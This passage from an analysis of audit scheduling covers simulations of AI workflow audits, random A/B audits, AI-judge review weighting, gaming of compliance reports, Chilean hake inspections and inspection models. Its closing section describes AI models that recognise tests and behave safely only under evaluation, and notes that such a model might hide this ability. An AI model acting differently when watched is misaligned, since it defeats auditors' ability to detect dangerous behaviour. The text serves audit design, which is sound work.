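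The greedy rule skips the baseline because the baseline has no value in the current step. In the original two-name example, an auditor who skipped the first test could still run both tests later. But after an update, the old version may no longer be available to run the baseline on.

The auditor may not know whether an update is coming. Suppose each audit costs 1, knowing the effect of an update is worth 5, and the later audit is useless without a baseline audit. If an update comes, an auditor with a baseline gains 5 − 1 = 4 from the later audit. The baseline is therefore worth its cost of 1 if the probability of an update is above 25%.

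The baseline should also be recent. If the model drifts as fast as the interview agent did and the baseline is five weeks old when the update arrives, the audits remove 61% of the uncertainty instead of 82%. The best date for the baseline is just before the update, and a six-monthly audit would fall on that date only by chance.

Keeping the old version of a model can be cheaper than auditing it. If the developer archives each version, the auditor can wait until the new one looks suspicious and then test both. A firm that rents its model from a vendor may be unable to archive it, but it can save a sample of outputs every week and pay reviewers to score them only if a question arises. The same reviewers can then score the old and new samples, so the firm won't mistake a change of reviewers for a change in the model.

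A baseline from before an update is useful when the decision depends on what changed, such as whether to reverse the update or whether a repair worked. If the only question is whether the model meets a fixed standard, an audit after the update is enough.

An audit schedule also needs dates for preparations. Suppose it takes four weeks to arrange access to a developer's logs, and a fault that auditors can find only in the logs costs 5 units a week. Arranging access in advance then saves 20 units if such a fault occurs. If the arrangement costs 1 unit, it is worth making once the probability of such a fault exceeds 5%, even though the arrangement alone reveals nothing about the model.

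## Simulated audits of AI workflows

Most proofs about audit schedules assume that the auditor knows how the audited system changes. A simulation doesn't need that assumption and can test several schedules against the same faults. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (Wang, 2026) does this for an organisation that can send its work down either of two routes.

Each run has 160 periods of 32 tasks, and each error subtracts 3 from the total value. Route B is worth 0.82 per task before errors and always has an error rate of 8%, so its net value is 0.58. Route A is worth 1 before errors. In the stable setting its error rate is always 4%, for a net value of 0.88. In the shifting setting the rate alternates between 4% and 25% every 40 periods, and at 25% route A's net value is 0.25. The organisation should use route A whenever that route's error rate is below 14%.

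Only audits reveal route A's errors. An audit costs 0.20, and its result arrives in the next period. An audit is useful only for choosing the route, because it does not correct the output it checks. The organisation estimates the error rate from audit results from the last 12 periods and a prior belief equivalent to one error in ten earlier audits.

Wang compares several fixed audit rates with two other schedules. The periodic schedule audits 40% of tasks for three periods in every twelve and 2.5% in the other nine. The adaptive rule audits 40% while the probability that route A exceeds the 14% threshold is between 10% and 90%, and 2.5% otherwise. Each change of rate costs 0.50. The adaptive rule is a heuristic rather than a non-myopic plan, because it changes the rate in response to results without comparing an audit's benefit with its cost, in the current period or later ones.

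### When not auditing wins

In the stable setting, not auditing scored 0.880 per task over 400 runs. Auditing at fixed rates of 2.5%, 5% and 10% scored 0.861, 0.864 and 0.858. Route A was the right choice throughout and the prior belief already favoured it, so audits could only cost money or mislead.

The lowest audit rate, 2.5% of tasks, produced misleading estimates. Audits at this rate cost only 0.005 per task, but the score fell by 0.019. With about ten results in memory, two errors raise the estimated error rate to 3/20, or 0.15, and the organisation switches to the worse route. If the true error rate is 4%, ten audits find two or more errors about 6% of the time. At a 10% audit rate, the organisation has about 38 results in memory and rarely makes this mistake, but audits cost 0.02 per task.

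Wang then varied the memory in a separate set of 200 runs for each case. The table gives the net value per task.

| Setting and memory | No audits | Fixed 5% | Fixed 10% | Fixed 40% | Periodic | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable, 6 periods | 0.881 | 0.859 | 0.856 | 0.801 | 0.845 | 0.854 |
| Stable, 12 periods | 0.881 | 0.865 | 0.859 | 0.801 | 0.853 | 0.867 |
| Stable, 24 periods | 0.881 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.801 | 0.853 | 0.872 |
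| Shifting, 6 periods | 0.566 | 0.644 | 0.659 | 0.628 | 0.647 | 0.664 |
| Shifting, 12 periods | 0.566 | 0.652 | 0.660 | 0.612 | 0.660 | 0.668 |

When the error rate shifts, every schedule beats not auditing, and the adaptive rule does best. In the 400-run comparison, it beat auditing at a fixed 10% rate by only 0.0086 per task, or about 1.3% of the total value. That lead shrinks to about 0.006 if auditing route A while route B is in use requires an extra output that subtracts 0.20 from the value.

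Whether to audit at all matters much more. Compared with not auditing, the adaptive rule with a 12-period memory loses 0.014 per task in the stable setting and gains 0.102 in the shifting one. An organisation that doesn't know which setting it is in should therefore use the adaptive rule if it puts the chance of shifts above about 12%.

The periodic schedule does badly with a six-period memory, probably because the results of the three intensive periods have all dropped out of memory by the tenth period of the cycle. With a 12-period memory, it matches the fixed 10% rate but spends about a third more on audits and rate changes.

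A long memory helps only in the stable setting. In the shifting one, a 24-period memory lowers the fixed 10% rate's score to 0.634. Wang found a similar pattern in a simulation of a team that audits three workflows over 48 rounds. If the best workflow changed halfway through, the team scored 0.480 when it kept every result and 0.576 when it kept only the last eight rounds. If nothing changed, discarding old results barely lowered the score, from 0.480 to 0.479.

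### Better decisions that cost too much

The next table adds the cost of the audits back to the net value to show how good the routing decisions were in the shifting setting with a 12-period memory. Perfect knowledge of the error rate would be worth 0.73.

| Audit rate | Value before audit costs | Cost of audits | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.566 | 0 | 0.566 |
| 5% | 0.662 | 0.010 | 0.652 |
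| 10% | 0.680 | 0.020 | 0.660 |
| 40% | 0.692 | 0.080 | 0.612 |

Raising the audit rate from 10% to 40% improves the decisions by 0.012 but costs 0.06. The extra audits add little because, for several periods after the shift, most of the results in memory still date from before it.

The adaptive rule can have the same problem. When the error rate changed every ten periods and the memory was 24 periods, it scored 0.562, compared with 0.581 for the fixed 10% rate. A memory that long mixes good and bad spells, and their average error rate, 14.5%, is almost exactly at the threshold. The rule's estimate therefore probably stayed near the threshold, which kept the audit rate at 40% most of the time. The fixed rate's audits also added little, since always using route B without auditing would have scored 0.58.

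In another of Wang's simulations, a team uses audits to learn which of 58 ways of organising human and AI reviewers works best. When AI reviewers often copied answers they had been shown, the audits led the team to an arrangement with an error rate of 1.8%, compared with 3.5% for a fixed arrangement in which three AI reviewers judged each answer separately. But the fixed arrangement had the higher net value, 0.871 against 0.861. The reduction in errors added about 0.052 per task to the audited team's net value, while the audits subtracted 0.057. The audited team had the lower net value in five of the six environments that Wang tried.

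Two changes would have made the audits worthwhile. The first was to spread their cost over more tasks. Each round had 4,096 tasks, and the audited team would have broken even at about 5,000. The second was to stop auditing after the first round. A single round identified the best arrangement 98% of the time, so a team that audited once and kept its choice would have scored about 0.91, provided nothing changed later.

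### A look-ahead rule that never audits

In the two-route model, Wang also tested a rule with some foresight. In each period, the rule calculates how much the results of 0, 1, 4 or 16 audits would improve the next choice of route. It then multiplies that improvement by 16, as if it would last for 16 periods. Wang chose this multiplier from four candidates in trial runs.

The rule accounts for lasting benefits but not for later audits or possible shifts in the error rate, so it is still a heuristic, unlike the solved plans for inspecting cracked components. Its results depended heavily on the prior belief about route A.

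| Prior error rate (weight in audits) | Stable: fixed 10% | Stable: adaptive | Stable: look-ahead | Shifting: fixed 10% | Shifting: adaptive | Shifting: look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (2) | 0.848 | 0.853 | 0.834 | 0.662 | 0.675 | 0.676 |
| 10% (10) | 0.858 | 0.865 | 0.866 | 0.662 | 0.671 | 0.660 |
| 5% (20) | 0.860 | 0.872 | 0.880 | 0.647 | 0.657 | 0.567 |

In the last row, the look-ahead scores are almost the same as those for not auditing. The prior is so confident that 16 audits would change the route only if at least five found errors, and the rule calculates a 1.3% chance of that. The calculated value of the 16 audits is 0.027 per task, below their cost of 0.116, so the rule schedules none. Without audit results, the belief stays the same, and the rule repeats this calculation in all 160 periods, including during route A's two bad spells.

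A true non-myopic plan would account for the chance of a shift, so the probability of a fault would rise until an audit was worthwhile. A minimum audit rate would also prevent the deadlock, and the organisation could set one without knowing how often shifts occur.

### Random audits of changes that skipped testing

Companies can create a similar blind spot when they stop testing the changes they trust most. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) studies firms that use offline evaluations to decide which changes to an AI product to release. An offline evaluation scores the product's outputs on a set of test tasks, often with an AI judge. An A/B test is slower but more direct, because it gives the change to a random group of users and measures what happens.

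In Schultzberg's example, a firm runs a customer support agent. The firm releases a change to the agent without an A/B test if the evaluation score rises by at least 2.94 percentage points, rejects the change if the score falls by at least 3.02 points, and runs an A/B test if the result is in between. The upper threshold is set so that a change that raises the score by exactly 2.94 points has a 10% chance of not helping users, and the chance is lower for larger increases.

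Once the firm adopts this rule, it gets no user data on the changes it releases based on score alone. Schultzberg proposes a fixed schedule in which the firm runs A/B tests on a constant share of these changes, chosen at random, as it releases them.

In one simulation, a firm considered 150 changes per period. From the seventh period on, each point of true score gain above 2 lowered the expected benefit to users. This could happen if developers tuned their changes to score well on the evaluation. Without audits, the firm released about 19 changes per period based on score alone, and 31% of them were harmful, three times the promised limit.

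With an audit rate of 0.4, the firm detected the break in 96% of runs, at a median of 3.5 periods (about 27 audits) after it began. Harmful releases after the break fell from 59 to 23 per run. The firm raised a false alarm before the break in 2.5% of runs.

Two cheaper monitors use data that the firm already has. One tracks the evaluation scores themselves, but the break changed only what a high score meant for users, not the distribution of scores. The other tracks the A/B tests that the firm still runs on changes with middling scores. Because evaluation scores are noisy, a few of the affected changes ended up in those tests, but too few to stand out. This monitor detected the break in only 1.7% of runs and raised false alarms before the break in 4.7%.

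More A/B tests on changes with middling scores would not, in general, reveal how often high-scoring changes cause harm. Schultzberg proves that the results of such tests are compatible with any rate of harm among the high-scoring changes. A greedy audit rule based on the firm's own estimates would do no better, because the firm considers the highest-scoring changes the safest and would audit them last. Random selection works because it does not depend on those estimates.

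How the firm responds to the finding also matters. In Schultzberg's simulation, the firm made 31 harmful releases after the break when it used the audit data to recalculate its thresholds, and 23 when it returned to A/B testing every change. No rule that released changes based on score alone could have brought the share of harmful releases below 21%.

Schultzberg does not give a best audit rate, but it can be roughly calculated by assuming that detection always takes about 27 audits, the chance of a break is 2% per period, and a break adds five harmful releases per period until the firm detects it. The best rate is then about 0.4 if a harmful release costs 20 times as much as an audit, and about 0.2 if it costs five times as much. As with the interview agent's audit interval, a fourfold increase in the loss only doubles the best rate.

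The simulation covers one kind of break and does not measure how often evaluations predict user behaviour well enough for a firm to skip A/B tests. On 183 real headline tests from the website Upworthy, Schultzberg's evaluation explained only about 2% of the variation in the effect on clicks. The rule allowed no releases without an A/B test, so there would have been nothing to audit.

### Auditing after seeing a cheap score

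An AI judge can also help decide which individual outputs people should audit. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies a manager who wants to find the best of several customer service set-ups, such as chatbots. An AI judge scores each case for about $0.01. After seeing the score, the manager can pay about $0.20 for a human review.

The manager cannot rely on the judge alone. If the judge's bias differs between set-ups, even unlimited scores may lead the manager to choose the wrong one. Reviewing only suspicious cases creates another bias. Suppose 80% of cases are routine and 95% of those are handled well, while the other 20% look suspicious and only half are handled well. The true success rate is 86%, but a manager who reviews every suspicious case and a tenth of the routine ones will find a rate of 63% among the reviewed cases.

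The remedy is to record the probability π of reviewing each case and weight the result by 1/π. Each reviewed routine case then counts ten times, and the estimate returns to 86%. Ao and colleagues apply the weights to the difference between the human verdict and the judge's score:

estimated quality = average of F + (A/π)(Y − F)

F is the judge's score, Y is the human verdict, and A is 1 if someone reviewed the case and 0 if not. The correction works only if every case has some chance of review, so an adaptive rule again needs a minimum review rate.

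The review rate should be higher where the judge makes larger errors. For a given number of reviews, the best rate is proportional to the typical size of the error. In simulations with invented data, reviewing more often where errors were larger cut total cost by 48–50% compared with reviewing all cases at the same rate. The saving depends on how much the errors vary. If two equally common kinds of case have typical errors of 0.2 and 0.3, varying the rate reduces the number of reviews needed for the same precision by only about 4%. If a tenth of cases have typical errors of 0.5 and the rest 0.1, the reduction is about 42%.

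On the real task of sorting support tickets, the method chose the best set-up in all 40 trials and reduced audit costs by 90%. With 40 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 7%.

Human reviewers take time, so Ao and colleagues also allow for delayed results. They prove that the method stays valid if it uses only the results that have arrived. The monetary cost does not change, and the decision comes later by at most the longest delay. In simulations with delays, the method still consistently found the best set-up and took only slightly longer.

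Delay does so little harm here only because the set-ups do not change while the manager waits. In Wang's shifting setting, each extra period of delay would keep the organisation on the wrong route for one more period after each shift. With three shifts in 160 periods, each extra period of delay loses about 0.006 per task, which is most of the adaptive rule's lead over the fixed 10% rate. Delay would also make a fixed schedule less effective, so slow reviews reduce the value of auditing in general.

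The review rule is adaptive but does not plan the whole search. In a revised version of the work, Ao and colleagues come closer to such a plan with a new algorithm that jointly chooses which set-ups to run on a case and whether to pay for a review. One review can serve several set-ups. They prove that deciding on a review after seeing the scores can be strictly cheaper than deciding beforehand. They also prove that the algorithm approaches the lowest possible cost, but only as the permitted chance of error goes to zero, and only if the truth is among a finite list of models specified in advance.

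### A learned schedule for stored data

Lin and colleagues' storage scheduler has a non-myopic objective, because its neural network learns from whole simulated years to keep long-run costs low. The table lists some of the 13 methods they compared.

| Method | Transaction cost | Days to detection | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily audit, 10% sample | 49.7 | 2.0 | 50.4% |
| Weekly audit, 1% sample | 2.6 | 16.1 | 58.0% |
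| Rule based on the probability of a malicious node | 45.1 | 3.9 | 56.9% |
| Lin and colleagues' scheduler | 8.4 | 9.1 | 7.5% |
| A2C, another learned scheduler | 6.3 | 14.7 | 5.1% |

The comparison leaves out a more sensible fixed schedule, an audit every five days. After five days about 25 blocks are corrupt, so a 10% sample would miss the problem only about 8% of the time. This schedule would cost about 10, which is a fifth of the daily schedule's cost and close to the learned scheduler's result. Most of the gain may therefore come from spacing the audits out rather than from adapting to their results.

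The learned scheduler also has no formal guarantee. The operator sets a ceiling on the miss rate, and training raises the penalty for misses whenever the rate exceeds it. With a ceiling of 5%, the trained scheduler had a miss rate of 7.5%. When Lin and colleagues applied the same penalty to another learning method, the penalty reached its maximum and the method ended up auditing every day, as the fixed schedule does.

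They recommend hard limits on the time between audits and a fixed, frequent schedule to fall back on when data are missing or unlike the training data.

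## Audited parties that know the dates

In the simulations of AI workflows, faults appeared at the same times regardless of the audit schedule, but a company that knows when the auditor is coming can behave well that day and relax afterwards. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) calls this "window dressing". Keeping the dates secret is often an effective remedy, though in some settings announced dates do as well or better.

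### Six years of reports

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports one figure about itself, such as the share of its moderation decisions that were correct. They base the setting on the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to publish reports every six months in addition to their annual audits. The simulation has 12 rounds, or six years of half-yearly reports.

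The true figure usually starts at 0.5 and changes at random by about 0.02 a round. In an audited round, the auditor learns the true figure and flags the report if the gap is too large to be sampling error:

|report − truth| > 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the reported figure and n is the number of people the report covers. If p is 0.5 and n is 1,000, the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.031.

Burnat and Davidson test five reporting strategies against five audit policies. The table gives the average number of rounds that pass before the auditor flags a report, counting a run with no flag as 12. Under the escalation policy, the auditor checks rounds 4 and 8. If it sees a gap above 0.04, it audits every later round. Rounds are numbered from zero, so an auditor who checks every third round starts after two rounds have passed.

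| Firm's strategy | One audit | Every third round | Four random rounds, published | Every third round, minimum sample of 500 | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 0.05 to the truth every round | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Reports the highest of five noisy estimates | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Reports the figure from two rounds earlier | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Cuts the sample to 100 and adds 0.05 | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
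| Adds 0.05 only in rounds without an audit | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The fourth row comes from runs where the true figure starts at 0.30, because the firm cuts its sample only when the figure is below 0.40.

The auditor never catches the firm in the last row, which knows the audit dates and reports honestly on those dates. This result follows from how Burnat and Davidson define the strategy rather than from the simulation, but it illustrates that random dates offer no protection if the auditor publishes them in advance.

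The third strategy, submitting an out-of-date report, is hard to catch because the true figure typically moves by only 0.028 in two rounds, which is within the auditor's tolerance. A single audit catches such a report only about 27% of the time.

More audits also mean more false alarms. When an honest firm's reports contained ordinary sampling error, four audits produced at least one false alarm in 16.5 to 19.5% of runs. A stricter threshold reduced this to between 4 and 6.5%. But with that threshold, an auditor who audited every third round took 4.2 rounds, instead of 2.7, to catch a firm that reported the highest of five estimates.

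### What secrecy adds

Burnat and Davidson then kept the four random dates secret and tried two simple strategies. In one, the firm adds 0.05 in every round. In the other, it guesses four audit dates, reports honestly on those and adds 0.05 in the other eight rounds. The auditor caught the firm in all 30 runs of each strategy, after 1.3 and 2.1 rounds on average. This is unsurprising, since a random guess has a 1 in 495 chance of matching all four dates.

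A firm that misreports less often is more likely to escape detection. Its chance of escaping is 67% if it misreports in one of the twelve rounds, 42% in two, and 14% in four. Secret dates therefore need to be combined with a penalty. Each false report has a one-in-three chance of being audited, so the fine for each one found has to be more than three times what the firm gains from that report.

Secret dates also stop deterring misreporting after the fourth audit if the firm knows there will be only four. It can then misreport safely for the rest of the period, which lasts 1.6 rounds on average. The auditor can avoid this by auditing each round with an independent one-in-three chance. The average number of audits is still four, but the firm can't use past audits to predict the next one.

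Burnat and Davidson also measure exposure, which is the number of people covered by a report multiplied by the size of its error, added up over the unaudited rounds. For a firm that always adds 0.05, exposure is 400 whether the dates are secret or published, because the simulated firm keeps misreporting after the auditor catches it. If the firm stopped as soon as it was caught, its exposure would fall to about 65 with secret dates but remain 400 if it knew the dates.

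The benchmark doesn't include the firm's gains or penalties and doesn't compute an equilibrium, so it cannot predict which strategy a real firm would choose. Burnat and Davidson chose values that make each form of cheating possible, rather than fitting them to platform data. Their results are best used to check an audit policy for loopholes.

### Why escalation and extra audits can fail

Escalation works well against a firm that always adds 0.05. The auditor finds the gap in round 4 and audits every later round, so exposure is 200, compared with 400 under audits every third round. But a firm that knows the dates of the two regular audits reports honestly on both. The auditor finds no gap and orders no extra audits, so the firm can misreport in the other ten rounds, and its exposure rises to 500. Escalation is then worse than auditing every third round, because it has only two regular audits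 instead of four.

The adaptive rule in the workflow simulations has the same weakness, because a developer who can recognise the routine audits can keep the audit rate low. An auditor who uses escalation should keep the dates of the routine audits secret too.

A firm can also avoid being flagged by weakening its evidence. If it cuts its sample from 1,000 people to 100, the auditor's tolerance at a reported figure of 0.5 widens from 0.031 to 0.098, so a false gain of 0.05 falls within it. Auditing more often doesn't help, because the auditor applies the same wide tolerance each time. Under the escalation policy, the gap is large enough to trigger extra audits, but even after eight audits the auditor has no grounds to flag a report.

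A minimum sample size solves this problem by letting the auditor catch the firm at the first audit, but the auditor also flags honest firms with few users. Combining results from several audits would be less harsh on those firms. Four reports of 100 people each amount to a sample of 400, for which the tolerance is just under 0.05, so the auditor would detect a constant bias of 0.05 by the fourth audit. The auditor would still need a rule for firms that cut the sample further.

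### Surprise visits to Chilean fish markets

Chile bans the sale of Pacific hake every September, while the fish breeds. For *Slippery Fish* (2022), Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak worked with the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, to randomize how it enforced the ban in 2015. They studied 106 circuits, which are groups of vendors who move together between street markets on set weekdays. Sernapesca inspected 83 of them and fined anyone selling hake $200, about two weeks' earnings.

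In 39 circuits the inspectors visited on a regular weekly timetable, and in 44 the researchers varied the days. Separately, 34 circuits received two visits a week and 49 received one. The inspectors didn't know about the study. To measure illegal sales, the researchers sent people posing as shoppers, who asked for hake even if the stall had none on display.

The next table gives the effect on the share of stalls offering hake, in percentage points, compared with circuits with neither inspections nor a publicity campaign about the ban. The figures for visible hake come from an earlier version of the study, *Enforcing Regulation under Illicit Adaptation* (Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak, 2018).

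| Inspection schedule | Fresh hake on display | Any hake, including hidden or "frozen" |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | −9 | −6 |
| Unpredictable | −24 | −19 |
| Twice a week | −6 | −7 |
| Once a week | −20 | −16 |

Unpredictable visits worked significantly better than predictable ones, whose effect could have been zero. The size of the benefit is uncertain, with a 95% range of about 1 to 38 points for unpredictable visits. The estimate for unpredictable visits held up when Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak allowed for effects on nearby markets without inspections.

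Vendors evaded the inspections. Some kept hake in a cooler behind the stall and sold it to customers who asked. Others put fresh fish on ice and claimed to have frozen it in August, before the ban, because inspectors rarely fined people for selling frozen hake. By the end of September, nearly 70% of the stalls still selling hake in the inspected circuits used one of these tricks. The researchers found neither trick in markets far from any inspected circuit. Hiding was about 3.5 times as common under frequent, predictable visits as under any other schedule, according to the 2018 version.

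Vendors also moved their sales. The same vendor was more likely to offer hake in markets and on weekdays without inspections. This evidence is weaker than the main comparison because Sernapesca, not the researchers, chose which market in each circuit to visit.

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's experiment is weak evidence for auditing less often. Weekly visits surprisingly appeared to work better than twice-weekly ones, and they suggest this is because vendors learn more about how inspectors search from each visit. But the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28), and the experiment covered only one month. In simulations of their model, frequent visits eventually work better, once vendors have learned all they can.

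It makes a stronger case for changing the method as well as the date. Random timing stops vendors from predicting the next visit, but vendors can still learn that inspectors don't look in coolers. Similarly, a developer can learn the test questions if every surprise audit uses the same ones.

Unpredictable visits raised Sernapesca's programme costs by about 10%, because inspectors had to be available for longer. Even so, infrequent, unpredictable visits appeared to be the most cost-effective option in the study, according to *Protecting Fisheries through Enforcement and Information Campaigns in Chile*, a summary by the research network J-PAL. Sernapesca later made its inspections less predictable and focused them on the most important markets.

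### When there are too few inspectors

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak's model also contains a case in which predictable visits are better. Vendors who have learned to hide their fish stop selling in a market only if the chance of a visit there is above

(v − c) / (Ω(1 − g))

where v is the gain from selling, c is the cost of hiding the fish, Ω is the fine and g is the chance that hiding works. With v = 1, c = 0.1, Ω = 18 and g = 0.7, the threshold is one in six.

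Suppose a vendor sells in two markets, and the inspectors can make only one visit every five days. If they divide their visits equally at random, the daily chance of a visit is 0.1 in each market, and the vendor keeps selling in both. If they always visit the same market, the chance there is 0.2, and the vendor stops selling there. With twice as many inspectors, random visits would deter sales in both markets.

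An AI regulator may also have too few auditors to deter misconduct across all of a developer's products. If so, it may do better to focus its audits openly on the most dangerous one.

### Incentives and information

Varas and colleagues look for the best way to inspect a firm while keeping the firm at full effort. The firm's product has either high or low quality, and effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public. The regulator imposes no fines, but the firm earns more when the public thinks the product's quality is high.

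Effort today therefore benefits the firm only after the next inspection. If that inspection is τ years away, the firm weights the benefit by e^(−(r + λ)τ), where r is its discount rate and λ is the rate at which the effect of today's effort on quality fades. In this model, the firm makes full effort if the expected weight is at least k(r + λ)/λ, where k is the cost of effort.

For example, let r be 0.1, λ be 0.9 and k be 0.45, so the required weight is 0.5. If the regulator inspects on the same date every year, the weight just after an inspection is only 0.37, and the firm has no reason to make an effort for nearly four months. To prevent this, the regulator must inspect every 8.3 months. If inspections are random and equally likely at any moment, an average of one a year is enough. The fixed schedule needs 44% more inspections because it gives the firm more incentive than necessary just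 before each date.

Some random inspections come soon after the last one, when the regulator still has a good idea of the firm's quality and so learns little. Fixed dates are better if the regulator mainly wants information and the firm needs little encouragement. If effort cost only 0.09 in the example, the required weight would be 0.1, and an inspection on the same date every year would always provide it. The regulator could then choose the interval only for the information it gives. If the regulator puts no value on information for its own sake, entirely random inspections are best.

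If both purposes matter, Varas and colleagues find that the best policy combines scheduled and random inspections. The regulator leaves a firm alone for a fixed period after each inspection, and the length of that period may depend on the result. When the period ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and the rest at random times, with a constant chance of inspection from then on. An AI regulator could do this with two lists, one of recently audited models and one of models that might be audited at any time.

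Under this policy, the firm in Burnat and Davidson's model could misreport without risk until the initial period ends, because it knows that no audit can come before then. Varas and colleagues avoid this problem because quality in their model persists, so a firm that neglects it while inspections are paused may still have low quality when they resume. The policy therefore works much better for faults that take months to repair than for settings a developer can change overnight.

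### Audits that look into the past

A known audit date is less of a problem if the audit can uncover what happened before it. Suppose an audit always reveals whether a developer has ever cut corners on a project, and the regulator ends the project if the developer has. Tidying up before the audit is then useless. The best audit timing depends on whether the developer's work mainly brings success sooner or mainly prevents failure, since either success or failure would end the project before the next audit.

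The following example compares a fixed audit every year with random audits that have the same expected discounted cost, using a discount rate of 0.1 a year. In the first row, successes arrive at a rate of 0.9 a year if the developer works properly, and there are no failures. In the second, failures arrive at a rate of 0.9 a year if the developer cuts corners, and there are no successes. Each number is the weight of the next audit for a developer who starts cutting corners right after the last one, and a higher number means stronger deterrence.

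| Main effect of proper work | Fixed yearly audits | Random audits at the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Brings success sooner | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Prevents failure | 0.37 | 0.49 |

In the first case, a developer who cuts corners delays success, so the project is still running when the audit comes. An honest developer may already have finished, which saves the regulator the cost of that audit. Random audits waste money because some come before an honest developer has finished. In the second case, a developer who cuts corners may have a failure before the yearly audit. The chance of an early audit is valuable here because the regulator has nothing left to threaten after a failure.

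Fixed dates are best if proper work raises the rate of success by more than it reduces the rate of failure, and random dates are best if the reverse is true. If the two effects are equal, the schedules are equally good. Varas and colleagues' case for random inspections therefore depends partly on their assumption that an inspection reveals only current quality.

Audits that sometimes miss past misconduct should be further apart, because a second audit soon after the first would probably miss it too. Fixed dates can therefore be best even for work that mainly prevents failures, if the effect on failures isn't too large. If the effect is large, the best schedule has a period without audits after each audit, followed by random audits.

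Keeping a deployed AI model safe mostly means preventing failures, which favours random audits. A team funded to repair a known weakness is working towards a success, so announced reviews suit it better. Both conclusions assume that evidence survives until the audit.

Reliable records can therefore partly replace secret audit dates. In Burnat and Davidson's benchmark, an auditor who audited every third round and checked the original data from the previous two rounds would catch the date-aware firm at the first audit. For an AI system, this means keeping logs that the developer can't alter, along with the model versions and settings in use at the time. These logs are much less useful if the developer decides which interactions to record.

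Announced dates can also suit arrangements where firms report their own lapses. Wagner and Knoepfle (2021), in *Relational enforcement*, model a firm that can fall out of compliance by chance even when it makes an effort, and a regulator that wants the firm to admit this voluntarily. The best arrangement they find uses regular inspections, which the regulator suspends while the firm reports that it is out of compliance. An AI regulator likewise has little reason to use an audit to confirm a fault that the developer has already admitted.

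Some audits need notice for practical reasons. US workplace safety law prohibits advance warning of inspections but allows it when the workplace has to make special preparations. An AI auditor who needs secure access to a developer's systems may have to announce the visit, but can still keep the choice of tests secret.

### When the model recognises the test

A secret date helps only if the audited party can't recognise the audit when it arrives. This matters most if the model itself behaves differently under test, because it can do so without advance notice. Since 2025, developers and outside researchers have reported that some advanced models write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and that this *evaluation awareness* can affect their behaviour. A model may also recognise a test without writing anything about it, so the absence of such comments doesn't prove that the test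 was convincing.

Suppose a model behaves dangerously in 2% of the relevant real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves safely in those. Its failure rate under test is 0.2%, so an auditor needs about 1,500 test cases, rather than about 150, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If the model recognises every test, the auditor will see no failures, however many cases they run and whenever the audits happen. In the benchmark, a firm that recognised each audit in time to report honestly would also escape detection under a secret schedule.

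Auditors can avoid the problem by reviewing a random sample of real outputs afterwards, as the trainers did with recordings of the interview agent, because the model then has no test to recognise. But ordinary use may include very few of the dangerous situations that auditors most need to examine, so they still need artificial tests. These should be harder to recognise if auditors build them from real tasks and change only the critical details. Auditors can also mix test cases with real ones and measure how well the model tells them apart, although a model that hides its behaviour might hide this ability as well.
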